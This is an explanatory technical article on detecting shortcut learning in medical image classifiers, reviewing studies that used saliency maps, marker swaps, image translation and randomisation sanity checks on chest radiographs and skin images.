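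### Two datasets from four repositories

Early in the pandemic, radiographs of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and many developers took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement. Their Dataset I combined 112,120 negative radiographs from the NIH with 408 radiographs, about three quarters of them positive, from GitHub-COVID, an online repository of images taken from journal figures and websites. Dataset II seemed better matched because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the 96,270 negative images came from one hospital (the PadChest collection) and the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals in a different period (BIMCV-COVID-19+).

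In either dataset, a classifier can score almost perfectly just by recognising which repository an image came from. The researchers call this worst-case confounding. Joseph Janizek, one of the study's lead authors, told the University of Washington's Allen School that techniques for correcting milder associations don't work when the source and the diagnosis coincide perfectly.

The main model was a DenseNet-121, which the team trained five times on each dataset. According to DeGrave's thesis, which gives the fullest account of the study, the models trained on Dataset I had an average AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from Dataset I and 0.76 on Dataset II. For the models trained on Dataset II, the AUROC fell from 0.995 on held-out images to 0.70 on Dataset I. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the models trained on Dataset I lost about half of their advantage over guessing, and those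 trained on Dataset II lost 60%.

A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts. The network design could be the cause, but nine alternatives, from custom COVID-19 networks to a logistic regression, showed the same gap. The labels could also differ in meaning, because journal figures tend to show obvious disease, while many Spanish patients were positive only on a laboratory test. When the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the AUROC still fell from 0.973 to 0.74. Shortcuts were the best remaining explanation, but none of these tests identified a specific shortcut.

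### What the maps highlighted

DeGrave and colleagues computed maps with Expected Gradients, using COVID-negative training images as references. On one negative radiograph, the map highlighted the lungs but also the laterality marker. On one positive radiograph, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs, and on another, only the diaphragm stood out. Other maps highlighted image borders, shoulders, the outline of the heart, and arrows that journal authors had drawn on the figures.

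A highlighted arrow in a journal figure is plainly not evidence of disease, but a highlighted heart or diaphragm is harder to interpret. The researchers suspected these regions because radiologists don't routinely use them to assess COVID-19 and because their appearance varies with positioning and projection. Their suspicion is plausible, but a highlighted diaphragm could also reflect disease in the lowest part of the lung, right beside it.

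The team also averaged the images in each repository, pixel by pixel, and found consistent differences in the markers and in the brightness of the borders. Averaging takes little compute and requires no classifier, so it is a good first step in any audit of pooled data. It shows which cues were available to a model, but not which ones the model used.

To check the maps, the team also took 100 images that the model classified as negative and replaced the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each with pixels from an average positive image. The model's output shifted significantly more than when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen pixels, so the highlighted pixels mattered as a group. But 10% of a 224-by-224 image is about 5,000 pixels, and a marker covers perhaps 64, so this check could not show whether the marker mattered.

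### The patch-swap test

To test the marker directly, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one positive and one negative radiograph and changed nothing else. Each image's log odds moved towards the class its new marker came from, as expected if the model relied on the marker's style.

The test for the shoulders was less direct. The shoulders tended to reach the top border in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones, and the maps highlighted them only in the positive images. When the researchers copied the collarbones and shoulders of a negative image into the same image's top corners, the model's output rose. The map of the edited image highlighted the shoulders, although the map of the original had not. Anyone who had looked only at maps of negative images would have missed this cue.

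| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Reported change | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to top corners, first image | −11.24 | −4.77 | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to top corners, second image | −8.75 | −3.33 | +5.42 | 6 of 1,000 |

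(For the first shoulder image, the two outputs actually differ by 6.47, so one of the published figures is slightly off.)

A change of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. It raised the negative image's probability from roughly one in a million to just under 50%. The opposite swap only lowered the positive image's probability from 99.995% to 98.8%. None of the four edits would have changed the diagnosis at a cut-off of 50%, so an auditor who recorded only diagnoses would have concluded that markers and shoulders had no effect.

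The last column of the table comes from the control. Pasting anything into a radiograph creates artificial edges and covers up whatever was there before, and either might disturb the model. To measure this effect, the team repeated each edit with 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. They then calculated an empirical p-value:

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of random patches and r is the number that had a larger effect than the real edit. Adding 1 to both n and r treats the real edit as one of the possible patches, so p can never be zero. For the positive image, p was 1/1,001 (0.000999), so no random patch lowered the output as much as the marker did. For the negative image, p was 5/1,001 (0.005), so four random patches had a larger effect. With only 19 random patches, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.05.

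The random-patch control shows that pasting alone does not cause the effect. But most random patches contain lung, bone or empty background rather than a bright letter, so the model might still respond to any unfamiliar bright object in that spot. A marker from another image of the same class would be a stricter control. If the model relies on the marker's style, swapping in that marker should change its output very little.

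Each p-value also describes only one image, no matter how many patches were used to calculate it. The team therefore repeated the marker swap on 20 randomly chosen radiographs with markers, ten from each class, and the shoulder edit on 20 random negative ones. They compared each edit with the average effect of 1,000 random patches on the same image. The test statistic was zero in both experiments, meaning the real edit had the larger effect in all 20 images each time. Exceeding the average is easier than exceeding the most disruptive patches, but the consistency is convincing. Experiments now supported the marker shortcut, which had previously been only an interpretation of coloured maps.

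### What the image-translating network added

DeGrave and colleagues also trained CycleGANs, networks that translate images from one collection into the style of another. One part of the network makes negative radiographs look positive, and a second part does the reverse. Two other parts are trained to distinguish real images from translated ones, which pushes the first two to produce more convincing translations. Training also penalises any difference between an original image and the result of translating it there and back, which discourages unnecessary changes.

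The translations added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the borders, in line with the maps. They also made both lungs more or less opaque, and opacity in both lungs is a real sign of COVID-19 pneumonia. A saliency map can highlight a lung, but it doesn't show what would have to change there. The translated images also showed differences that extend over large areas.

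Unlike some later generators of counterfactual images, these networks were trained without input from the classifiers, so they might have altered features that the classifiers ignored. The team therefore ran the classifiers on the translated images, and the AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 for Dataset II. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the classifiers mostly ranked the images by the class they now resembled. The translations must therefore have changed most of the features that the classifiers used. Because they changed markers, borders and lungs all at once, this experiment can't separate the effects of each.

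### Shortcuts that an outside test can share

A drop in performance at a new hospital exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there. Projection was one of these. In Dataset I, AP images made up 40% of the NIH radiographs and 26% of GitHub-COVID. In Dataset II, they made up 5% of PadChest and 58% of the COVID-positive collection. A model that learned from Dataset II to associate AP images with COVID-19 would do worse on Dataset I.

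Sex, by contrast, had a similar relationship to COVID-19 status in both datasets. Women made up 35.8% of GitHub-COVID compared with 43.5% of the NIH images, and 43.2% of the Spanish COVID-19 collection compared with 50.9% of the other Spanish collection. When the researchers retrained their networks to predict sex or projection, every AUROC was 0.949 or higher, even on images from the other dataset. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use sex as a shortcut and score better on the outside test as a result.

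Using sex as a shortcut could improve a classifier's performance only slightly. Ranking patients by sex alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54 in either dataset, far below the outside results of 0.76 and 0.70. Patient positioning may contribute more, because some aspects of it that are unrelated to projection also differed consistently between positive and negative images. The evidence that the classifiers used sex at all is also much weaker than the evidence on markers. The networks could learn to recognise sex, but nobody changed a patient's apparent sex and measured the effect on the prediction.

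DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their models' performance. They reason that half of the performance disappeared on outside data and that shared shortcuts explain some of the rest. The estimate is reasonable, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from signs of disease.

To remove the known shortcut, the team cropped the radiographs to the central 75%, which cut off the text at the edges, and retrained the models. Performance on outside data did not improve significantly. Given the swap results, the researchers think it more likely that the models switched to other cues, such as the size of the lungs in the frame, than that the markers never mattered.

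The team got a larger improvement by replacing the PadChest images with negative radiographs from the same hospitals and period as the positive ones. Although the new training set was about a twentieth of the size, the AUROC on Dataset I rose from 0.70 to 0.80, close to the 0.79 on held-out images from the new set. The researchers also compared the old and new models' maps for 21 radiographs and judged that the new model depended less on shortcuts in 19 of them. In the other two, it gave more weight to a gas bubble in the stomach and to a medical device.

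### Maps of a hospital detector

In 2018, Zech and colleagues published maps with bright laterality markers. These maps are easy to misread because they explain a separate network, which the researchers trained to recognise the hospital, and do not explain the pneumonia classifier. The separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH radiographs and 99.98% of Mount Sinai radiographs. Its maps show that the markers identify the hospital. The experiment with different pneumonia rates, described earlier, showed that the pneumonia classifier used differences between the hospitals. Neither result shows which cue the pneumonia classifier used, and the researchers did not test the markers by swapping them.

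Zech and colleagues divided each radiograph into a 7-by-7 grid and calculated how strongly each cell indicated that the image came from the NIH. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such cells. A map of these scores would be bright almost everywhere. To bring out the most influential regions, they subtracted the average score from each cell in their example images, which made the metal marker stand out. An auditor who saw only these examples might propose covering the marker, although most of the image would still reveal the hospital.

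### Dark corners in skin images

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying device held against the skin. Its lens and contact plate block some light from the edges of the sensor, so many images have dark corners. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) points out that the shape of this dark area differs between devices, and therefore between clinics, so it acts as a hidden label for the site, like a hospital's marker.

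Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 networks to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, with an average AUROC of 0.85. They made Grad-CAM and SHAP maps for a random selection of these models. Given the same image, one model correctly predicted melanoma with 99.9% confidence, while another with the same AUROC predicted a harmless mole with 99.6% confidence. The second model's maps highlighted the image's dark corners, and Young and colleagues concluded that it had learned a spurious correlation. They did not test this by brightening the corners or pasting them onto another image, so it was still a hypothesis, as was the interpretation of the COVID-19 maps before the marker swap.

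Later work suggests that dark corners do influence skin classifiers, though perhaps not in the way the maps imply. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes a network trained on 6,126 images without dark corners and tested on 4,124 images with them. Adding artificial dark corners to the training images improved the results, mainly because the network correctly identified more harmless lesions. Without them, the network had apparently treated dark corners as a sign of melanoma. Young and colleagues saw the opposite, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the model and its training data.

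A cue labelled "dark corners" may also be something else. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) found Grad-CAM too coarse for such artefacts, so it examined which images a network treated as similar. The network responded to oval outlines, which can come from dark corners but also from gel bubbles, ink marks or the border of a large lesion. A map can show where a cue lies, but the auditor has to guess what it is. Pasting a dark ring, a bright ring and an ink circle around the same lesion would help distinguish these possibilities.

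### The multi-centre COVID-19 benchmark

The classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues examined were trained on an extreme kind of dataset. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten published model designs on more ordinary data, 20,515 radiographs from 25 British hospitals. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out images from the same collection, 0.78 at a hospital in Leeds and 0.71 at one in Granada. Several of the original papers had reported AUROCs above 0.90.

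Grad-CAM maps of that model's correct positive predictions highlighted the lower lungs, which is clinically reasonable, and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient-based maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and printed annotations. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a similar finding for a different type of model. When the researchers asked a general-purpose model to separate normal from abnormal chest radiographs, one of the concepts it used most was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and ECG leads.

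Harkness and colleagues suspect that the bright heart borders reflect projection. AP images made up 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negative ones, and the model produced more false positives on AP images. Classifying these data by projection alone would give an AUROC of about 0.59, so a model could benefit from learning it. But patients who need AP images are also sicker, and other lung diseases could cause the extra false positives. The lower score in Granada, where all the images were PA, is also consistent with a projection shortcut, but that hospital's much narrower definition of a COVID-19 case could explain it too.

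The team then cropped the radiographs to the lungs and retrained the three best models. Performance in Leeds fell slightly, which Harkness and colleagues attribute to the loss of annotations and other shortcuts outside the chest. Wires and tubes cross the chest, so they remained in the cropped images, and the maps still highlighted them. The study included no swaps or erasures, so it is uncertain how much the wires, annotations or heart borders affected the predictions.

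### A reading procedure

Earlier COVID-19 studies typically published one to three maps and reported no sign of shortcuts, but that is too few maps to rule shortcuts out. If a cue lights up in a fraction f of all maps, the chance that n randomly chosen maps all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a cue that appears in 20% of maps, three maps miss it about half the time, while 30 miss it about once in 800. To have a 95% chance of seeing a cue that appears in 5% of maps, an auditor needs 59 maps. DeGrave and colleagues sampled 100 radiographs from each dataset and sorted them by whether the marker lit up, did not light up or was absent. Radiographs without a marker need their own category because the useful figure is how often a marker lights up when it is present.

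The auditor should draw a random sample of this size from each group that might carry a different cue. The samples should cover positive and negative images from every hospital or repository, and include both correct and wrong predictions. The shoulders in the COVID-19 study show why both classes are needed. All maps should explain the same output and use the same colour scale.

Maps should be compared between groups, because a single map reveals little about whether its prediction is right. Young and colleagues had suggested that a map centred on an irrelevant region could serve as a warning to ignore that prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a related idea by measuring how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. At the hospital that supplied the training data, this measure separated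 a DenseNet-121's correct positive calls from its false alarms with an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing, while the model's own confidence achieved 0.65. As a group, however, the maps for five of six findings were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the training hospital. In a second model, a vision transformer, some of the shifts went the other way, so a difference between groups is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself mean that the model is less reliable.

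At least one person reading the maps should know how hospitals produce the images. A radiographer will recognise a marker style or an unusual position that a programmer would overlook, and a radiologist can judge whether a highlighted diaphragm might reflect disease. Someone who knows how the developers assembled the dataset should join them. It helps if two people sort the maps independently, using categories they agreed on beforehand and without knowing which hospital or class each image came from. DeGrave and colleagues call this work highly labour-intensive.

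The readers then choose an edit for each region that lights up more often in one group than in another.

| Highlighted region | First edit to try | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Marker or printed text | Swap it between a positive and a negative image | Random patches of the same size, and a marker from the same class |
| Shoulders or top corners | Move the shoulders up or down | Random regions moved to the same place |
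| Image border | Exchange border strips between repositories | Strips from another image in the same repository |
| Wire or tube | Paint it out | Paint out a similar shape nearby |
| Dark corners on a skin image | Add or remove the dark ring around the same lesion | A ring of the same shape in normal skin colour |
| Heart border or diaphragm | No clean local edit; compare AP and PA images of patients with similar disease | Patients matched for severity |

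The auditor needs to edit the highlighted cue even when every reader agrees about the maps, because a map can highlight text that doesn't affect the model's output. The auditor should edit at least 20 randomly chosen images, in both directions where possible, and record the change in log odds. If the output barely changes, a second cue may be supplying the same information. The auditor should then edit both cues together, for example by swapping the marker and the border strip.

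## Checking whether the model used the highlighted region

A laterality marker is small, white and sharp-edged, and these properties can raise its attribution scores regardless of what the model has learned. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline is biased towards white pixels, and sharp edges can stand out in a map even when the network's weights are random. A marker may also help a model correct for something else in the image, even if the marker itself doesn't predict the disease. To interpret a marker that is bright on a saliency map, an auditor needs to know how bright it would be for a model that had learned nothing from it.

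### Watermarks with and without information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured this with photographs of cats and dogs, using three versions of a collection with 4,800 images of each animal. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark with a logo and some text appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut. In the balanced version, the watermark appeared on half of each class, so it did not help predict the label. The third version had no watermarks. The team trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random starting points for each of five random splits of the data.

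| Training images | AUROC on confounded test images | AUROC on balanced test images | AUROC without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The models trained on the confounded version lost 0.13 in AUROC when the watermark stopped predicting the class, while those trained on the balanced version scored about the same on all the test images. Only the confounded models had learned a shortcut, but the watermark also affected the third group. That group's AUROC was lowest on the test images where most watermarks were on dogs, probably because the unfamiliar logo pushed these models towards "cat". The cleanest comparison is therefore between the confounded and balanced models.

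The researchers then computed maps for every test image, once with the watermark and once without. They used deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, and Gradient SHAP, a close relative of Expected Gradients. For each map they calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

RIW = (mean absolute score of the watermark's pixels) / (mean absolute score of all pixels)

The table gives the values for watermarked images, averaged over cats and dogs. A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel scored twice as high as the average pixel. On images without the watermark, the same pixels averaged between 1.0 and 1.2.

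| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter, no model | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The last row comes from a Laplace filter, which adds the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The filter doesn't use a classifier, but it highlighted the watermark about as strongly as Integrated Gradients did for the balanced models.

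Clark and colleagues summarized the results with R², the share of the variation in RIW that a factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. Training on the confounded rather than the balanced version explained only 2% to 3%. Adding the third group raised the share explained by training to between 8% and 31%, but largely because the maps highlighted the watermark most in models trained on images without watermarks.

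The 3% figure makes the maps look slightly worse than they are, because it pools images with and without the watermark, and training could hardly affect the watermark's score on images that lack it. On watermarked images alone, LRP-αβ gave the watermark a score of 2.0 for the models that used the shortcut and 1.7 for those that did not. Every other method also gave a higher score for the models that used the shortcut. But an auditor usually has only one model, and cannot tell from its map whether a score of 1.8 is high or low.

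A second experiment separated brightness from edges. The team reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest, and retrained the models. The pictures contained the same information, and the AUROCs hardly changed. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now scored lower than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients also gave it less weight in the confounded and balanced models. The scores from these three methods had mostly depended on the size of the input numbers. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, which suggests they respond more to edges.

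Clark and colleagues also tested a diffuse cue, the overall lightness of the image, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Models trained on the confounded version had an AUROC of 0.968 on similar images but only 0.643 on balanced ones, while models trained on the balanced version had about 0.89 on both. The networks received hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs, so the researchers could measure how much of the attribution went to lightness. For four of the five methods, this share rose with the brightness of the test image, however the model had been trained. Only deconvolution behaved as an auditor would want, giving lightness extra weight on altered images only when the model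 had learned lightness as a shortcut.

### How far the result carries over to radiographs

The study included no medical images, and it tested one small network design with each method's default settings. It did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion. The researchers took absolute values, and signed maps might have separated the models better. RIW compares the watermark with the average pixel, not with the animal, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the animal may have scored at least as high as the watermark on some images.

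The watermark was also much larger than a radiograph marker, covering 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12% of the image, compared with about 0.1% for a marker. But a lead letter is opaque and often the whitest object on the film, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline is likely to produce false alarms on markers. Their rate on radiographs would have to be measured separately, for example with planted hospital tags.

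Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-evaluate earlier successes of saliency maps, since the maps may have highlighted the shortcuts only because they were conspicuous. This is a fair criticism of studies that relied on the maps alone. The finding about markers in the COVID-19 classifiers still holds, because DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers and the predictions changed.

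### Markers that help without predicting the disease

Sometimes a model uses the highlighted marker even though the marker is not a shortcut. Suppose a film's exposure shifts its brightness by an amount h unrelated to disease. The lung's brightness is x₁ = y + h, where y is 1 for disease and −1 for health. The marker's brightness is x₂ = h, because only the exposure affects it.

| Patient | Shift h | Lung x₁ | Marker x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
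|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Disease | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Healthy | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Healthy | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The lung alone gives an AUROC of 0.75 and the marker alone gives 0.5. A model that computes z = x₁ − x₂ is always right, because subtracting the marker removes the effect of the exposure. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, a variable that is unrelated to the label but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a clinical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, yet a good model uses age to interpret the reading because normal blood pressure rises with age.

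For the first patient in the table, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the lung 3 and the marker −2. On a map of absolute values, the marker receives 40% of the total. It can receive more than half. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the best linear classifier for two features whose noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Relative to the informative feature, the uninformative one gets the weight

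w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this ratio is −1.01, so a plain gradient map would show the uninformative feature as slightly more important than the other. The same problem affects LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It also affects the common test that removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how much performance drops, because removing a suppressor makes the model worse.

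Editing the marker doesn't show whether it is a suppressor or a shortcut either. Raising x₂ by 2 on the first film lowers z from 1 to −1 and flips the diagnosis, so the model relies on the marker even though the marker does not predict the disease. Two further checks can distinguish the two cases. One is to tabulate the cue against the label in the training data. In the example, both classes have the same marker values. The other is to measure how the model's output varies with the cue across unedited films. Wilming and colleagues describe a method based on the covariance between each feature and the output. In the example, this covariance is 1 for the lung and 0 for the marker. The direction of an edit's effect also helps distinguish them. In the COVID-19 study, each swapped marker moved the output towards the class the marker had come from, as a shortcut would.

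Relying on a suppressor can reduce a model's performance at another hospital. If every marker there is 0, the model's output is just x₁ and its AUROC drops to 0.75. By contrast, the balanced models in the watermark study performed no worse on images without watermarks. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many explanation methods failed to rate suppressors as unimportant. It cautions that the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and probably varies by field.

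### Random weights and shuffled labels

An auditor can check whether an attribution method responds to the model at all by destroying what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the map after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. A map that looks the same before and after either change cannot explain what the original network learned.

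The tests used a standard photograph classifier and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. When the weights were randomized, plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, as did the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. For example, in a network trained to estimate bone age, the guided backpropagation map for a child's hand radiograph was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with random weights.

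On the Integrated Gradients map, a bird in one photograph remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost immediately. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies gradients by the image, which leaves a picture of the image even when the gradients are random. Anyone who judged the map by eye would have missed the change.

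Edges can appear for a similar reason. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer, which slides one 3-by-3 filter with weights w over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂z/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

Here k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly lit area, all nine values of a are the same, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. At the edge of a white letter, some values are 1 and others 0, so the gradient changes and traces the letter's outline. The outline appears even with random weights. The derivation covers a single layer, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

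### Criticisms of the randomisation test

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent Integrated Gradients, responded to an earlier workshop version of this work. They objected to how the test had measured similarity for their method. About 80% of a typical digit image is black. With a black baseline, all those pixels score zero whatever the weights are, which pushes the rank correlation of absolute scores towards 1. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly the value for two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same image. With signs kept, it fell to zero. The 2018 conference paper addressed these points by reporting signed and absolute scores separately. A problem remains for anyone who displays absolute values, as many programs do.

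The result of a sanity check also depends on the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a map of a handwritten digit should highlight the digit for a trained network, and may also do so for an untrained one because the image contains no other object. Similar maps therefore do not prove that the method ignores the model. They built tasks in which only one of several objects determined the label, such as the espresso when photographs of an espresso and a baboon were placed side by side. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the check.

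A chest radiograph can have the same weakness as the digit. If the marker is the only bright object outside the body, a saliency map may highlight it for both trained and random networks, even when the trained network relies on it.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. The test often uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for unrelated ones. One of its factors is

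(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero and therefore a very low similarity, which counts as an excellent result. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so part of their success in the test may be due to the noise.

The other objection is that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if these do not respond to a region, no later layer can. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a correct map should also stay similar. In a separate test, they blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and measured the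 drop in the model's output. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

None of the critics disputes that a map has to depend on the model. Binder and colleagues would keep randomisation as a pass-or-fail test but stop using it to rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld warn that even as a necessary condition it may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. An auditor can still use the test to reject a method if they randomise every layer, confirm that the model's output has changed, keep the signs of the map's values and include images with several conspicuous objects. Passing is weak evidence for a method. Integrated Gradients passes when the signs are kept, but in the cat and dog photographs it highlighted the uninformative watermark nearly as strongly as the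 informative one.

### Two tests on chest radiographs

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the randomisation test to radiographs, and also tested localisation and consistency. They trained classifiers for pneumothorax on 8,646 images and for pneumonia on 12,039, and compared eight attribution methods. A method passed the randomisation test if its maps from the trained and fully randomised networks were less similar to each other than the trained network's maps for two different patients, averaged over 50 pairs.

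Five methods failed on the pneumothorax dataset, and two of them, Integrated Gradients and XRAI (which groups Integrated Gradients scores into regions), also failed on pneumonia. Plain gradients failed only on pneumothorax. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets. Guided backpropagation also passed on both, although it had failed on photographs and on the hand radiograph. The pass mark may explain this, because it is easier to reach when the maps for different patients are similar. Chest radiographs resemble one another, so a method that mainly traces outlines may produce similar maps for different patients.

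The team measured localisation with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the expert's outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The table compares the maps with a network trained specifically to find the abnormality and with a single fixed map made by averaging all the outlines in the training and validation images.

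| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI did significantly better than the average outline, which depends on neither the patient nor the model. On pneumonia, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation located the disease no better for the trained classifier than for one with random weights, and SmoothGrad located it better with random weights. A map can therefore highlight the right part of the lung without reflecting anything the model has learned.

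The maps also differed between models. When Arun and colleagues trained the same network design twice on the pneumothorax images, the SSIM between the two sets of maps ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, compared with 0.98 for two localisation networks. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can rely on different cues, and a good method should then produce different maps, so the low values are not necessarily errors. But an auditor should not assume that a map from one trained copy applies to another.

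The second test, from the study that introduced CheXlocalize, a public set of expert outlines on chest X-rays, used radiologists as the standard. The study compared seven attribution methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how well people agree. The study scored each map by its intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. It also recorded how often a map's brightest point fell inside the reference outline.

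Grad-CAM on the combined output of 30 trained DenseNet-121 networks generally did best. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gaps were largest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). It did worse on small, elongated or irregular findings, and somewhat better when the model was more confident.

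The result for support devices, which include tubes and wires, is the most relevant to shortcuts. The model detected them with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point fell on a device in only 36% of cases, and the IoU was 0.16. The model's task was to find the devices, so it presumably used them. If a pneumothorax classifier relied on chest drains, Grad-CAM could easily highlight the lung beside the drain instead.

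Localisation scores need careful interpretation in an audit because they depend on both the map's quality and the model's behaviour. Arun and colleagues note that a chest tube may lie mostly outside the pneumothorax outline. If a model relied on the tube, a map that correctly showed this would score lower than one that wrongly highlighted the lung.

### Comparing a marker with a reference

The easiest check on a highlighted marker is to run an edge filter over the same films. The auditor calculates the marker's relative importance on both the map and the filtered image, as Clark and colleagues did for the watermark. If the two values are similar, the map adds no evidence beyond what the film already shows. The model may still be using the marker, since a marker can be both conspicuous and a shortcut. In the watermark study, the watermark's relative importance was 1.8 on Integrated Gradients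 maps for models that used the shortcut, and 1.7 on the edge-filtered images.

A stricter comparison requires a second model that has had no reason to learn the cue. This model should be trained on films in which each marker style is equally common among sick and healthy patients. The auditor can arrange this by choosing the films or by pasting markers in. The watermark study suggests that a model trained on films without markers would be a poor reference. In that study, the watermark scored highest in the models trained without watermarks (2.4 with Integrated Gradients), so a comparison with them would have hidden the other models' reliance on the shortcut.

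Shuffling the labels is a quicker way to make the marker uninformative, because it breaks the link between every cue and the diagnosis. But a network that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels may use the exact position or shape of a marker to recognise individual films. Its maps might then highlight markers for a reason that does not apply to the audited model.

The auditor needs several reference models because maps vary so much between copies of the same network. The p-value formula from the marker swap also applies here, with reference models in place of random patches, so the auditor needs at least 19 reference models to reach a p-value of 0.05. The reference models should share the audited model's design and training procedure, and all the maps should explain the same output on the same films.

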